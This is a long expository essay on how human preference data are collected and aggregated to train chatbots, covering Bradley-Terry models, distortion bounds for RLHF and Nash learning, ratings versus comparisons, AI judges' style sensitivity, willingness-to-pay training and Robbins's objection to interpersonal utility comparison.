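| Mean rating | 3.06 | 5.65 | 6.65 |

C, the answer with the highest mean rating, now comes first. It also wins 63 percent of comparisons with A and 51 percent with B, so majority labels from a large enough panel would choose it too. The 51 people who slightly prefer A often choose C by mistake, while the other 49 almost never choose A over C. This difference in error rates adds information to the data about how strong people's preferences are.

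This works only if the errors come from weak preferences. A respondent who clicks at random because the task is boring produces the same data as one who has no preference between the answers. The formula also uses the same β for everyone, so a careful person with mild views looks like a careless person with strong ones.

Even when the assumption holds, win rates don't in general determine average welfare. In each of the following populations, exactly half of all choices between answers X and Y go to X.

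| Population | Average value of X | Average value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone values both at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half value only X, at 1; half value only Y, at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18.7% value only X, at 1; 81.3% value only Y, at 0.1 | 0.187 | 0.081 |

The first population is indifferent and the second is evenly divided. In the third, a minority with strong feelings balances a much larger group with weak ones, and X is worth more than twice as much as Y on average. A developer who saw only the win rate could not tell these populations apart.

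This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve is steep near zero and flattens as the difference in value grows. The minority in the third population cares ten times as much as the majority, but each of its members moves the win rate only 4.3 times as far from 50 percent as a majority member does. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that win rates can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average welfare unless the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in value.

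### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They measure an alignment method by its distortion:

distortion = (best achievable average value) / (average value under the method), in the worst possible population

A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the most value possible, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

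They proved that when each respondent makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The proof uses a population like the third one above, but with a long list of answers. One answer resembles X, all the others resemble Y, and every win rate is 50 percent. The data don't show which answer is the valuable one, so no method can do better than guessing, and with a long list a guess is almost always wrong.

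One method achieves this bound exactly. It builds on maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses a lottery, meaning a probability for each answer, instead of a single winner. To compare two lotteries, one draws an answer from each and asks which a random respondent would prefer. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it more than half the time. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. If three answers beat each other in a circle by equal margins, it gives each a third of the time. In the basic income example, it would choose A if people never erred, and C when β is 4.6.

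Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a chatbot. Engineers fit a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, without scoring each answer separately. They then train the chatbot against versions of itself, rewarding it for answers that people would prefer to its opponent's. They aim for an equilibrium, in which no other chatbot that stays equally close to the starting model would win more than half the time.

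The guarantee follows from that property because the trained chatbot also wins at least half of its comparisons against the chatbot with the highest average value. Gölz and colleagues bounded the Bradley-Terry curve above and below by straight lines, which lets them turn a statement about win rates into one about average values. If the trained chatbot's average value were worse than the best one's by more than the factor in the formula, it would lose to that chatbot more than half the time.

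For RLHF without a drift penalty, the proof uses the straight-line bounds twice. The Borda winner does well against the average opponent, so the proof has to compare both the winner and the best answer with that average. The resulting bound is the square of the other bound.

| Chance of picking a worthless answer over a perfect one | β | Distortion of Nash learning, the best possible | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift penalty |
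|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

In the middle row, where the error rate is 1 percent, Nash learning has a distortion of about 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. At that distortion, people get at least 43 percent of the best possible average value. The guarantees get worse as respondents become more reliable, because people who never err reveal nothing about how much they care.

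RLHF does much worse with the drift penalty. Gölz and colleagues describe three answers, which I'll call popular, passable and niche. Most people love the popular answer, and see a little value in the passable one and none in the niche one. A tiny minority loves only the niche answer. Nearly all the comparisons involve the popular answer, which easily beats both others. The majority's slight preference for the passable answer over the niche one hardly affects these comparisons, while the minority's choices lift the niche answer's win rate just above the passable answer's, so the niche answer gets the higher score.

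This would do no harm if the chatbot could give the popular answer. But suppose the starting model almost never gives that answer, and the penalty keeps the chatbot too close to the starting model to change this. The chatbot then has to choose between the other two answers, and the scores favor the one that almost nobody wants. In examples of this kind, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. It can even grow without limit if the developer draws the two answers in a pair in a correlated way. Tournament pairing of the kind that Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested is correlated in this sense, so a developer who uses it to save effort can't rely on the Borda theorem. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

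In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up that shares an author with the first paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Otherwise, the loss is roughly proportional to β times the size of the mismatch. They conclude in their plain-language summary that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ. I find this more relevant to practice than the exponential result, since a developer can avoid much of the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own answers. Reusing comparisons of an older model's answers is riskier.

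All these bounds rest on strong assumptions. Each person's values must lie between 0 and 1 and be comparable with everyone else's, a kind of comparison that Arrow rejected. Everyone must have the same β and answer sincerely, and the supply of respondents must be effectively unlimited. The analysis also covers only one prompt at a time and leaves out the errors a reward model makes on answers that nobody has compared.

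Distortion is also a worst-case measure, and the loss with real opinions may be far smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with ratings they had held back. They compared each group's average welfare with its average welfare under the best fixed policy for that group. For the worst-off group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Their method, which can choose different coffees for different groups, reduced it to 1.08. But four coffees are an easy test, and few people hold minority views about coffee as strongly as they do about politics or religion.

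### More than one comparison per person

The lower bound depends on each respondent answering only once. If respondents answered the question about X and Y twice, without remembering their first answer, the share who gave the same answer both times would distinguish the three populations, which look identical after one answer. That share would be 50 percent in the indifferent population, 98 percent in the evenly divided one, and 61 percent in the one with the strong minority.

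Agreement between two answers doesn't show which side has the strong feelings. If the minority had favored Y instead, the win rate would still be 50 percent and the agreement 61 percent. A third answer shows that it is the X side, because 23 percent of people choose X all three times and only 19 percent choose Y all three times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies this approach for ranking AI models by average value. Repeated answers show how consistently each person chooses, and so how large the difference in value is for that person. But people remember their answers, and someone who repeats one to seem consistent will appear to care a great deal.

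*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes between lasting disagreement among people, momentary wavering, and answers such as "equal" that a forced choice hides. It proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall lean toward one option. Asking the same person repeatedly measures lasting disagreement, and letting people abstain measures the answers that a forced choice hides. A developer needs both methods, because someone who thinks two answers are equally good may still pick the same one every time.

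Collecting more answers from each person helps only if the analyst takes into account which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each respondent makes several comparisons, because both methods pool all the choices. According to Ge and colleagues, developers typically don't record which respondent made which choice, though keeping an anonymous identifier for each respondent would take very little effort.

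Ge and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about single comparisons, from different assumptions. They describe each answer by a list of features and each respondent by a list of weights, so that an answer's value to a person is the weighted sum of its features. They also assume the developer can create pairs that differ in any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average value. This is compatible with Gölz and colleagues' result because Ge and colleagues scale every respondent's weights to the same length, which rules out a minority that cares ten times as much as everyone else about everything. Like normalizing ratings, this scaling fixes by assumption how much people care relative to one another, which comparisons can't measure.

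One comparison per person still doesn't reveal inequality. If half of the population wants the exact opposite of what the other half wants, every comparison splits evenly, whatever they disagree about. An answer that leaves everyone neutral has the same average value as one that half love and half hate. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, so a developer could prefer the answer with less inequality. A single comparison per person is also enough if respondents say whether their preference is strong. But "strong" then has to mean the same thing to everyone, and the French grading scales give some reason to doubt that it would.

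A developer can also show three answers at once and ask for the best. Suppose every pair splits 50–50. If two of the answers are near-duplicates, so that anyone who likes one likes the other, half of people will choose the third answer and the other half will be split between the duplicates. If people's opinions of the three are unrelated, each answer will be chosen by a third of people. The pairwise results are the same in both cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for values that follow a bell curve, best-of-three choices can reveal how opinions of different options are correlated, but pairwise choices can't.

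They then tested the idea on existing data about sushi, jokes and films, using each person's ranking of four items to predict that person's choice between two others. On the sushi data where everyone had ranked every item, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the same kind of model trained on pairs and 66 percent for a standard model much like Bradley-Terry. On most of the film data, the best-of-three model and the standard one were about equally accurate.

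The difference was clearer when the researchers used the models to design a menu of two kinds of sushi. The standard model's menu had fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which mostly please the same people. The best-of-three model's menu had ordinary tuna and sea urchin. Many people dislike sea urchin, but it appeals to those who don't care for tuna. More people found their favorite on this second menu. A developer who can offer only one answer gains less from this information than one who can offer several.

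## Ratings and rankings of the same chatbot answers

Engineers can also train a reward model on ratings, to predict the number a respondent would give each answer. If people's ratings and comparisons of the same answers matched, engineers could choose whichever format was cheaper. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), the first systematic comparison of the two formats for training chatbots, found that they gave conflicting results for most pairs of answers.

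### What counts as a disagreement

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen paid online workers rated 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same answers in 500 pairs. Workers comparing pairs could choose "equally good/bad" but were asked to do so sparingly. Both groups had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did both tasks for about 42,000 pairs.

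Bansal and colleagues turned each pair of ratings into a preference. An answer rated 5 beats an answer rated 4, and two answers rated 5 are equal. They counted the ratings and the ranking as agreeing only if both put the same answer first or both had the answers tied. The table shows the results for people, after the researchers combined three people's judgments of each item.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
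|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The three cells where the formats agree add up to 40.6 percent, so they disagreed on 59.4 percent of pairs. For GPT-3.5 the figure was 58 percent. (The paper's introduction has these two numbers the wrong way round.)

In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. This happened in 45 percent of all pairs for people and 49 percent for GPT-3.5. Outright reversals, where the ratings favored one answer and the comparison favored the other, made up 14.2 percent of pairs for people and 8.9 percent for GPT-3.5. Reversals were possible only when both formats produced a winner, which happened in just 41.5 percent of people's pairs and 23.2 percent of GPT-3.5's. In those pairs, the winners differed 34 percent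 of the time for people and 38 percent for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Ratings tie easily because the scale has only seven points and about 80 percent of answers scored above 4. Someone who gives two answers a 6 can't show a slight preference for one of them. In the comparisons, GPT-3.5 was instructed to choose one of the two answers, so the researchers asked it twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Its 47 percent tie rate therefore measures how often the order determined its choice.

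People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63 percent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers. When two people both had a preference, they usually chose the same answer.

Some of the 59 percent disagreement must come from having different people do the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues checked how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one of the two was "equal", and the score was 62.7 percent. Ratings and comparisons scored 63.1 percent by the same method, so changing the format altered the results about as much as changing the person did. Combining three people's answers should remove some noise, so the format probably has an effect of its own, but a smaller one than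 the 59 percent suggests. GPT-3.5 did both tasks and was hardly more consistent than the people, though its sensitivity to the order of the answers explains part of that. GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50 percent of pairs.

### What raters and comparers look at

The researchers' main explanation is that the formats disagree when the answers are similar in quality. When both formats favored the same answer, people's ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 1.58 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.28 points when the formats favored different answers. The smaller gap fits this explanation, but 1.28 points is still a sizable difference.

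A separate group of people explained their judgments in writing. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people that followed a long list of rules. Neither of the chatbot's answers contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the second, and one of them explained that it turned the task into a riddle while the first was boring. The people who rated the answers gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, because the second broke more of the rules. In this case the raters checked each answer against the instruction, while the people comparing the answers looked for differences between them, though a few examples can't show how common this is.

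Another test suggests that seeing the answers together makes the difference. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of both answers side by side, again from 1 to 7, and converted them into preferences. These disagreed with the preferences from separate ratings on 58 percent of 500 pairs, even though both formats used numerical ratings.

### Training on one format and testing on the other

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

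| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Each reward model did better when the evaluation used the format it was trained on, although the 0.7-point difference in the last column could easily be chance. The pattern was clearer with a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The model trained on ratings led by 47.7 to 42.0 percent when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, but trailed by 43.9 to 47.3 percent when GPT-3.5 compared them. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained on them with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the cause seems to be the judgments rather than the training formula. But GPT-3.5 supplied both the training data and the evaluations in these repeat experiments, so the results may partly reflect its tendencies.

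A developer who trains and tests in the same format is thus likely to get a flattering result.

### The same people rating and comparing

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a study by the chipmaker Nvidia, the same respondents used both formats. They saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call them equal, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal judgments.

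The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, but people who have just rated two answers side by side have an obvious reason to choose the one they rated higher. A correlation also gives little weight to disagreements about close pairs. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, respondents still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

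Wang and colleagues used these data to train reward models of both kinds on the same prompts and answers. The regression model learned to predict the helpfulness rating by minimizing the squared error. The Bradley-Terry models learned from the comparisons, and the researchers tried three ways of handling the strength of preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

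- ignore it and use the standard loss;
- use it as a weight: multiply the standard loss by m;
- use it as a margin: subtract m from the score gap before calculating the probability.

Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, and respondents called it much better. The loss is 0.31 without adjusting for strength of preference, 0.94 with the weight and 2.13 with the margin. The weight has the same effect as counting a "much better" judgment three times. The margin trains the model to score the preferred answer more than 3 points higher.

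The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that check whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, strength ignored | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

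Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the comparisons made good use of strength of preference. To combine them, the researchers trained the model on ratings and then on comparisons. They raised the accuracy to 94.1 by extrapolation, moving the model's parameters further in the direction they had moved during the second stage. The differences are small and come from a single benchmark, but they suggest that keeping strength of preference matters more than choosing between ratings and comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes replacing improvised weights and margins with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for predicting ordered categories.

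A regression model's scores keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a developer can, for example, discard every answer below 2. The final Bradley-Terry model's scores on the benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and they are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

### Mixing ratings and comparisons

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, estimate a single set of scores from both kinds of answer at once. Their method treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at a neutral point:

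comparison of A and B depends on (score of A − score of B)

rating of A depends on (score of A − neutral point)

The method estimates the neutral point along with the scores instead of assuming it is the middle of the scale. It chooses the values that make the answers most probable, with a pull toward zero that most affects items with few answers. Fageot and colleagues prove that raising an item's rating never lowers its score relative to the neutral point. They also prove that if the answers have a limited range, no single answer can move the scores by more than a fixed amount.

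They tested the method on 100 simulated items with known scores. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and every item mattered equally, comparisons alone were only slightly more accurate than ratings alone or an even mix of the two.

A mix of ratings and comparisons worked better than either format alone when three things changed: errors about the best items counted most, each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and the ratings were collected first and used to steer comparisons toward promising items. In one simulation with a large budget, the correlation with the true scores, weighted toward the best items, was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mix. Any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget did about as well.

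Ratings are an efficient way to sort many items roughly, but they measure every item against the same neutral point, so they give little information about the order of items far above it. Comparing the best items with each other reveals that order. A developer with thousands of candidate answers could therefore use ratings to discard the bad ones and comparisons to rank the best of the rest.

How much longer comparisons take than ratings depends on the task. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about ten seconds to rate a caption, much of it spent reading, and comparing captions was not significantly faster or slower. People agreed with each other more when comparing captions than when rating them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) found that people scored machine translations faster when they saw two side by side than when they saw one at a time.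 Showing three at once gave the best combination of speed and consistency.

The simulations also assume that a person's ratings and comparisons reflect the same underlying score. If raters check answers against the instructions while people making comparisons respond to whatever stands out, combining the data mixes two different judgments, and more data won't remove the difference.

### When AI models do the judging

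Developers increasingly use AI judges, language models that evaluate answers in place of people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily style misleads these judges. They had a model rewrite the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, complex or flattering without changing its content, then had the judge evaluate the answers again. The judge's preference flipped in about 35 percent of cases when it compared the answers and 9 percent when it scored them separately.

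Stability alone doesn't make a judge good, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly stable. When both answers in a pair followed all of the prompt's formatting rules, the judges did give them identical scores 85 to 93 percent of the time. When comparing the same pairs directly, they called only 2 to 7 percent a tie, although ties were allowed. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer broke the rules. When they made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, the judges became much worse at spotting the better answer by comparison but stayed about as accurate with scores. This is good evidence in favor of scoring when answers are checked against a stated criterion.

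Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, also found that comparisons exaggerate differences. Two older OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. They usually picked a winner, but on average 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority for that pair. Their average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes more of the conflict to coarse scores. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its own comparisons on 28 percent of pairs. A model that is 60 percent sure of a 4 reports a 4 whether the remaining 40 percent is on a 5 or a 3. Averaging over the probabilities gives 4.4 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. With this averaging and a 100-point scale, the conflicts fell to 22.6 percent for GPT-4o and from 23.3 to 14.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.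 Rounding therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the conflict between formats in these models.

Conflicts about individual pairs may do little harm to an overall ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) notes that under the Bradley-Terry model, a wrong verdict on two nearly equal items is almost as likely as a right one, so it barely affects the scores. In the study, AI judges compared 200 school texts, seeing each pair in both orders. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, picked the same text in both orders for only 22 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

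This is reassuring about the ties in Bansal and colleagues' data, but less so about the reversals, because raters scored those answers more than a point apart.

### Judgments of quality and judgments of value

The human ranking in Brocai and Becker's test came from teachers who chose which of two texts students would understand more easily. The teachers were all trying to judge quality by the same standard, and a researcher could check their answers by testing students. When teachers disagreed, at least one was wrong, so adding more teachers should bring the average closer to the truth.

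Whether a chatbot should give a verdict on basic income is a value judgment. People may disagree about it because they want different things, and a larger sample would only measure that disagreement more precisely.

Standard data-cleaning methods suit the first kind of judgment much better than the second. In the Nvidia study, the researchers kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They also dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Agreement between respondents rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

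Suppose the hundred people in the earlier example compared answers A and B. 51 would call A slightly better, 29 would call B much better, and 20 would call B slightly better. If three people drawn from a large population with these proportions judged the pair, the cleaning rules would discard it three times in four. The rules would keep the pair only when all three people preferred the same answer, which would make the data look reliable by removing the disagreement.

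Reward models trained on data with one right answer per prompt may also do worse where tastes differ. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in overall quality but appealed to different people.

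The distinction also affects what counts as a bias. Assertive wording is irrelevant to whether an answer followed formatting rules. But answers B and C about basic income differ mainly in how firmly they reach a conclusion, so a comparison influenced by assertiveness may reflect what people disagree about.

Bansal and colleagues' guidelines combined accuracy with personal opinion, so their figures can't show how often ratings and rankings would disagree about values alone. Separate questions would help, such as whether an answer is accurate and whether a chatbot ought to answer that way. Nvidia's respondents rated correctness separately from verbosity, which is closer to a matter of taste. A reward model trained on all five of their ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 for a model trained on helpfulness alone.

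## Willingness to pay as a measure of preference strength

Training changes a chatbot's answers to many prompts at once, and often improves some while making others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 examples during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. To judge whether such a trade is worthwhile, a developer needs to know which improvements matter most. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for each one.

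### Why comparisons can't choose between models

The paper's opening example compares two models on three prompts. The first model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second gives slightly better answers on the other two, each an improvement worth 0.2 units. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far better overall.

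Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best model. Their proof uses two models that differ on just two prompts. For example, model 1 might give the better answer to a medical question, while model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one cares more about medicine and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers model 2. The developers therefore produce identical comparison data, however many pairs they judge. A training method that receives identical data has to pick the same model both times, so it picks the wrong one for one of the developers.

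How often people choose one answer over another is an unreliable measure of how strongly they prefer it. People who care little about a difference may choose less consistently, but nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model would treat these two improvements as equally large. Most training datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they have no frequencies to use.

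The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible developer. It doesn't say how often comparisons pick the wrong model in practice.

### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum's respondents put the better of two answers on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money and take the worse answer. Training then minimizes

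loss = (score of better answer − score of worse answer − stated payment)²

A $5 improvement therefore counts as much as five $1 improvements. A rating scale doesn't guarantee this. The researchers tested a version called cardinal DPO, in which an answer's score is λ × log(its probability under the new chatbot / its probability under the starting model), where λ is again the weight on drift.

If the payments are accurate for every pair of answers, this method always finds the developer's favorite among the available models. This guarantee rests on the assumptions that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many dollars they have, and that a model's value is the sum of the values of its separate answers. The second assumption fails for a developer who wants a chatbot to be equally willing to joke about both political parties, because the value of a joke about one party depends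 on how the chatbot responds when asked for a joke about the other.

Five undergraduates and freelancers made more than 25,000 judgments of chatbot answers. Comparing two answers and adding a price took them roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than comparing alone. One pair received a high value of 6.34. The worse answer in that pair, to a question about data structures, was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In a pair that received 0.13, both answers explained what a nuclear family is.

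The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly. Only the relative amounts matter, so exaggerating by the same percentage on every pair would not affect the results, but exaggerating more for improvements that sound important would distort them. Some of the data used a different unit, with respondents valuing each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

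Each pair in the training data came from one person, so the data can't show whether another person would have given a similar price. In a small separate check, respondents' judgments agreed about 67 percent of the time.

The formula also assumes that one person's prices add up. Someone who would pay $3 to move from a first answer to a second, and $2 to move from the second to a third, should pay $5 to move from the first to the third. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on language models that estimated what a person would pay for various items. No single set of values could reproduce the models' answers. Replacing human respondents with AI models would save money, but the resulting prices might be inconsistent.

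### What the experiments found

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge each model as a whole. Respondents compared and priced the answers, then said which model they preferred. DPO counts each comparison equally, so it favors the model that wins more of the three prompts. Cardinal DPO also accounts for the size of the payments.

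Cardinal DPO selected the preferred model in 90.27 percent of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.29 percent. The two methods chose differently in 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of those and DPO in 16. These counts overlap because both methods count as right when the respondent likes the models equally, which apparently happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and DPO four times.

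The payments contained information that the comparisons lacked. But people who had just priced three improvements may have added up the prices when they judged the models, which would favor cardinal DPO. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the result may overstate its advantage. Comparisons alone were also enough to identify the preferred model five times out of six.

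In the simulated run, an existing reward model represented the developer's preferences. DPO learned only which of two answers scored higher, while cardinal DPO learned the exact difference in scores. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, with each method, and the same reward model then scored the results. Cardinal DPO's average improvement over the starting model was about 50 percent larger, and it scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that payments would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many payments as comparisons. The step counts support a figure closer to a seventh, and only for error-free payments, which people can't supply.

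The third experiment trained the same small model on the human payments.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, all pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred answer, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
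| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO was no better at getting preferences right overall, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more. Whitfill and Slocum had predicted this, because training should favor the largest improvements when a model has limited room to change. Favoring those improvements made the model worse on style.

Some of these measures favor cardinal DPO by construction. Weighting pairs by payment gives more credit for the pairs that cardinal DPO's training emphasized. Another reported result, a 56 percent smaller squared error in predicting payments, also favors cardinal DPO because it is trained to reduce that error. The importance ratings are better evidence because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, produced them without using the payments. Arena-Hard is also independent of the payments, though both models lost to GPT-4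 more than nine times out of ten.

The researchers give no margins of error for the table, which uses a λ of 0.1, and the results depended heavily on λ. At a λ of 0.01, the unweighted figures were 50.0 percent for DPO and 65.0 percent for cardinal DPO, and at 0.25 both were 34.0 percent. Cardinal DPO led on the importance-weighted measure at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

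Claude also classified pairs as differing in substance or style, and was instructed to count tone as style. But tone may be the main question for a developer asking the public how a chatbot should talk about politics.

### Adding up different people's dollars

Whitfill and Slocum say they want to satisfy one developer. They treat their five respondents as instruments for measuring that developer's values, and divide each person's payments by the standard deviation of that person's answers to put them on a common scale. They justify this by proving that multiplying every score by the same constant never changes which model is best. But dividing one person's payments by 2 and another's by 10 does change how much each person's answers count. That is reasonable if both people are estimating the same values in different units. Members of the public, however, may really differ in how strongly they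 hold their preferences, and the division would remove that difference.

Money can still serve as a common unit under a condition that Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, set out. Everyone's utility has to take the form

utility = value of everything else + money

so that t extra dollars always add t units, for anyone, at any level of wealth. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what people feel. Their condition says when a planner can defend treating people's utilities as amounts on one scale.

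The defense looks weak when some respondents are rich and others are poor. A rich person might offer $70 for an improvement and a poor person $10, even if it matters equally to both. The example of 100 people with opinions about basic income shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the 51 who slightly prefer the balanced summary, A, are richer than the other 49, and everyone says what they would pay to replace their least favorite answer with each of the other two. The 49 would pay $1 for each point on their rating scale.

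| What the 51 pay per point | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $102 | $361 | $461 | C |
| $3 | $306 | $463 | $461 | B |
| $7 | $714 | $667 | $461 | A |

Each person's opinion of the answers is the same in every row. Dividing each person's payments by their standard deviation would cancel the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much people care. Caradonna and Raines note that the economist Paul Samuelson condemned a related practice, adding up money measures of utility, as a "perversion".

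### Whether anyone can compare two people's preferences

Robbins (1932) made the classic objection to all such sums in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. Economists of the time often argued that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied that nobody could test this. People who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another can ask A or watch what A buys. But no question or observation, not even a blood test, would show whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000.

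Robbins imagined someone from another civilization who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. People in a democracy would find the claim hateful, but they couldn't show that it was false, or that their own assumption of equal capacity was true. The same problem affects the table above, where A would have won if the 51 had claimed that each of their points was worth ten of anyone else's.

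Robbins's argument also applies to a developer who adds up payments, since counting everyone's dollar equally is a comparison between people. Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons every day and that convenience or an ethical principle can justify them, but he objected to calling them science. In a later comment on the economist Roy Harrod, which appears in a 1997 collection, Robbins described the practical implications of his differences with Harrod as "very slender". A developer who decides how to weigh people is making policy, so Robbins's argument gives them a reason to state their assumption openly but no reason to stop weighing people.

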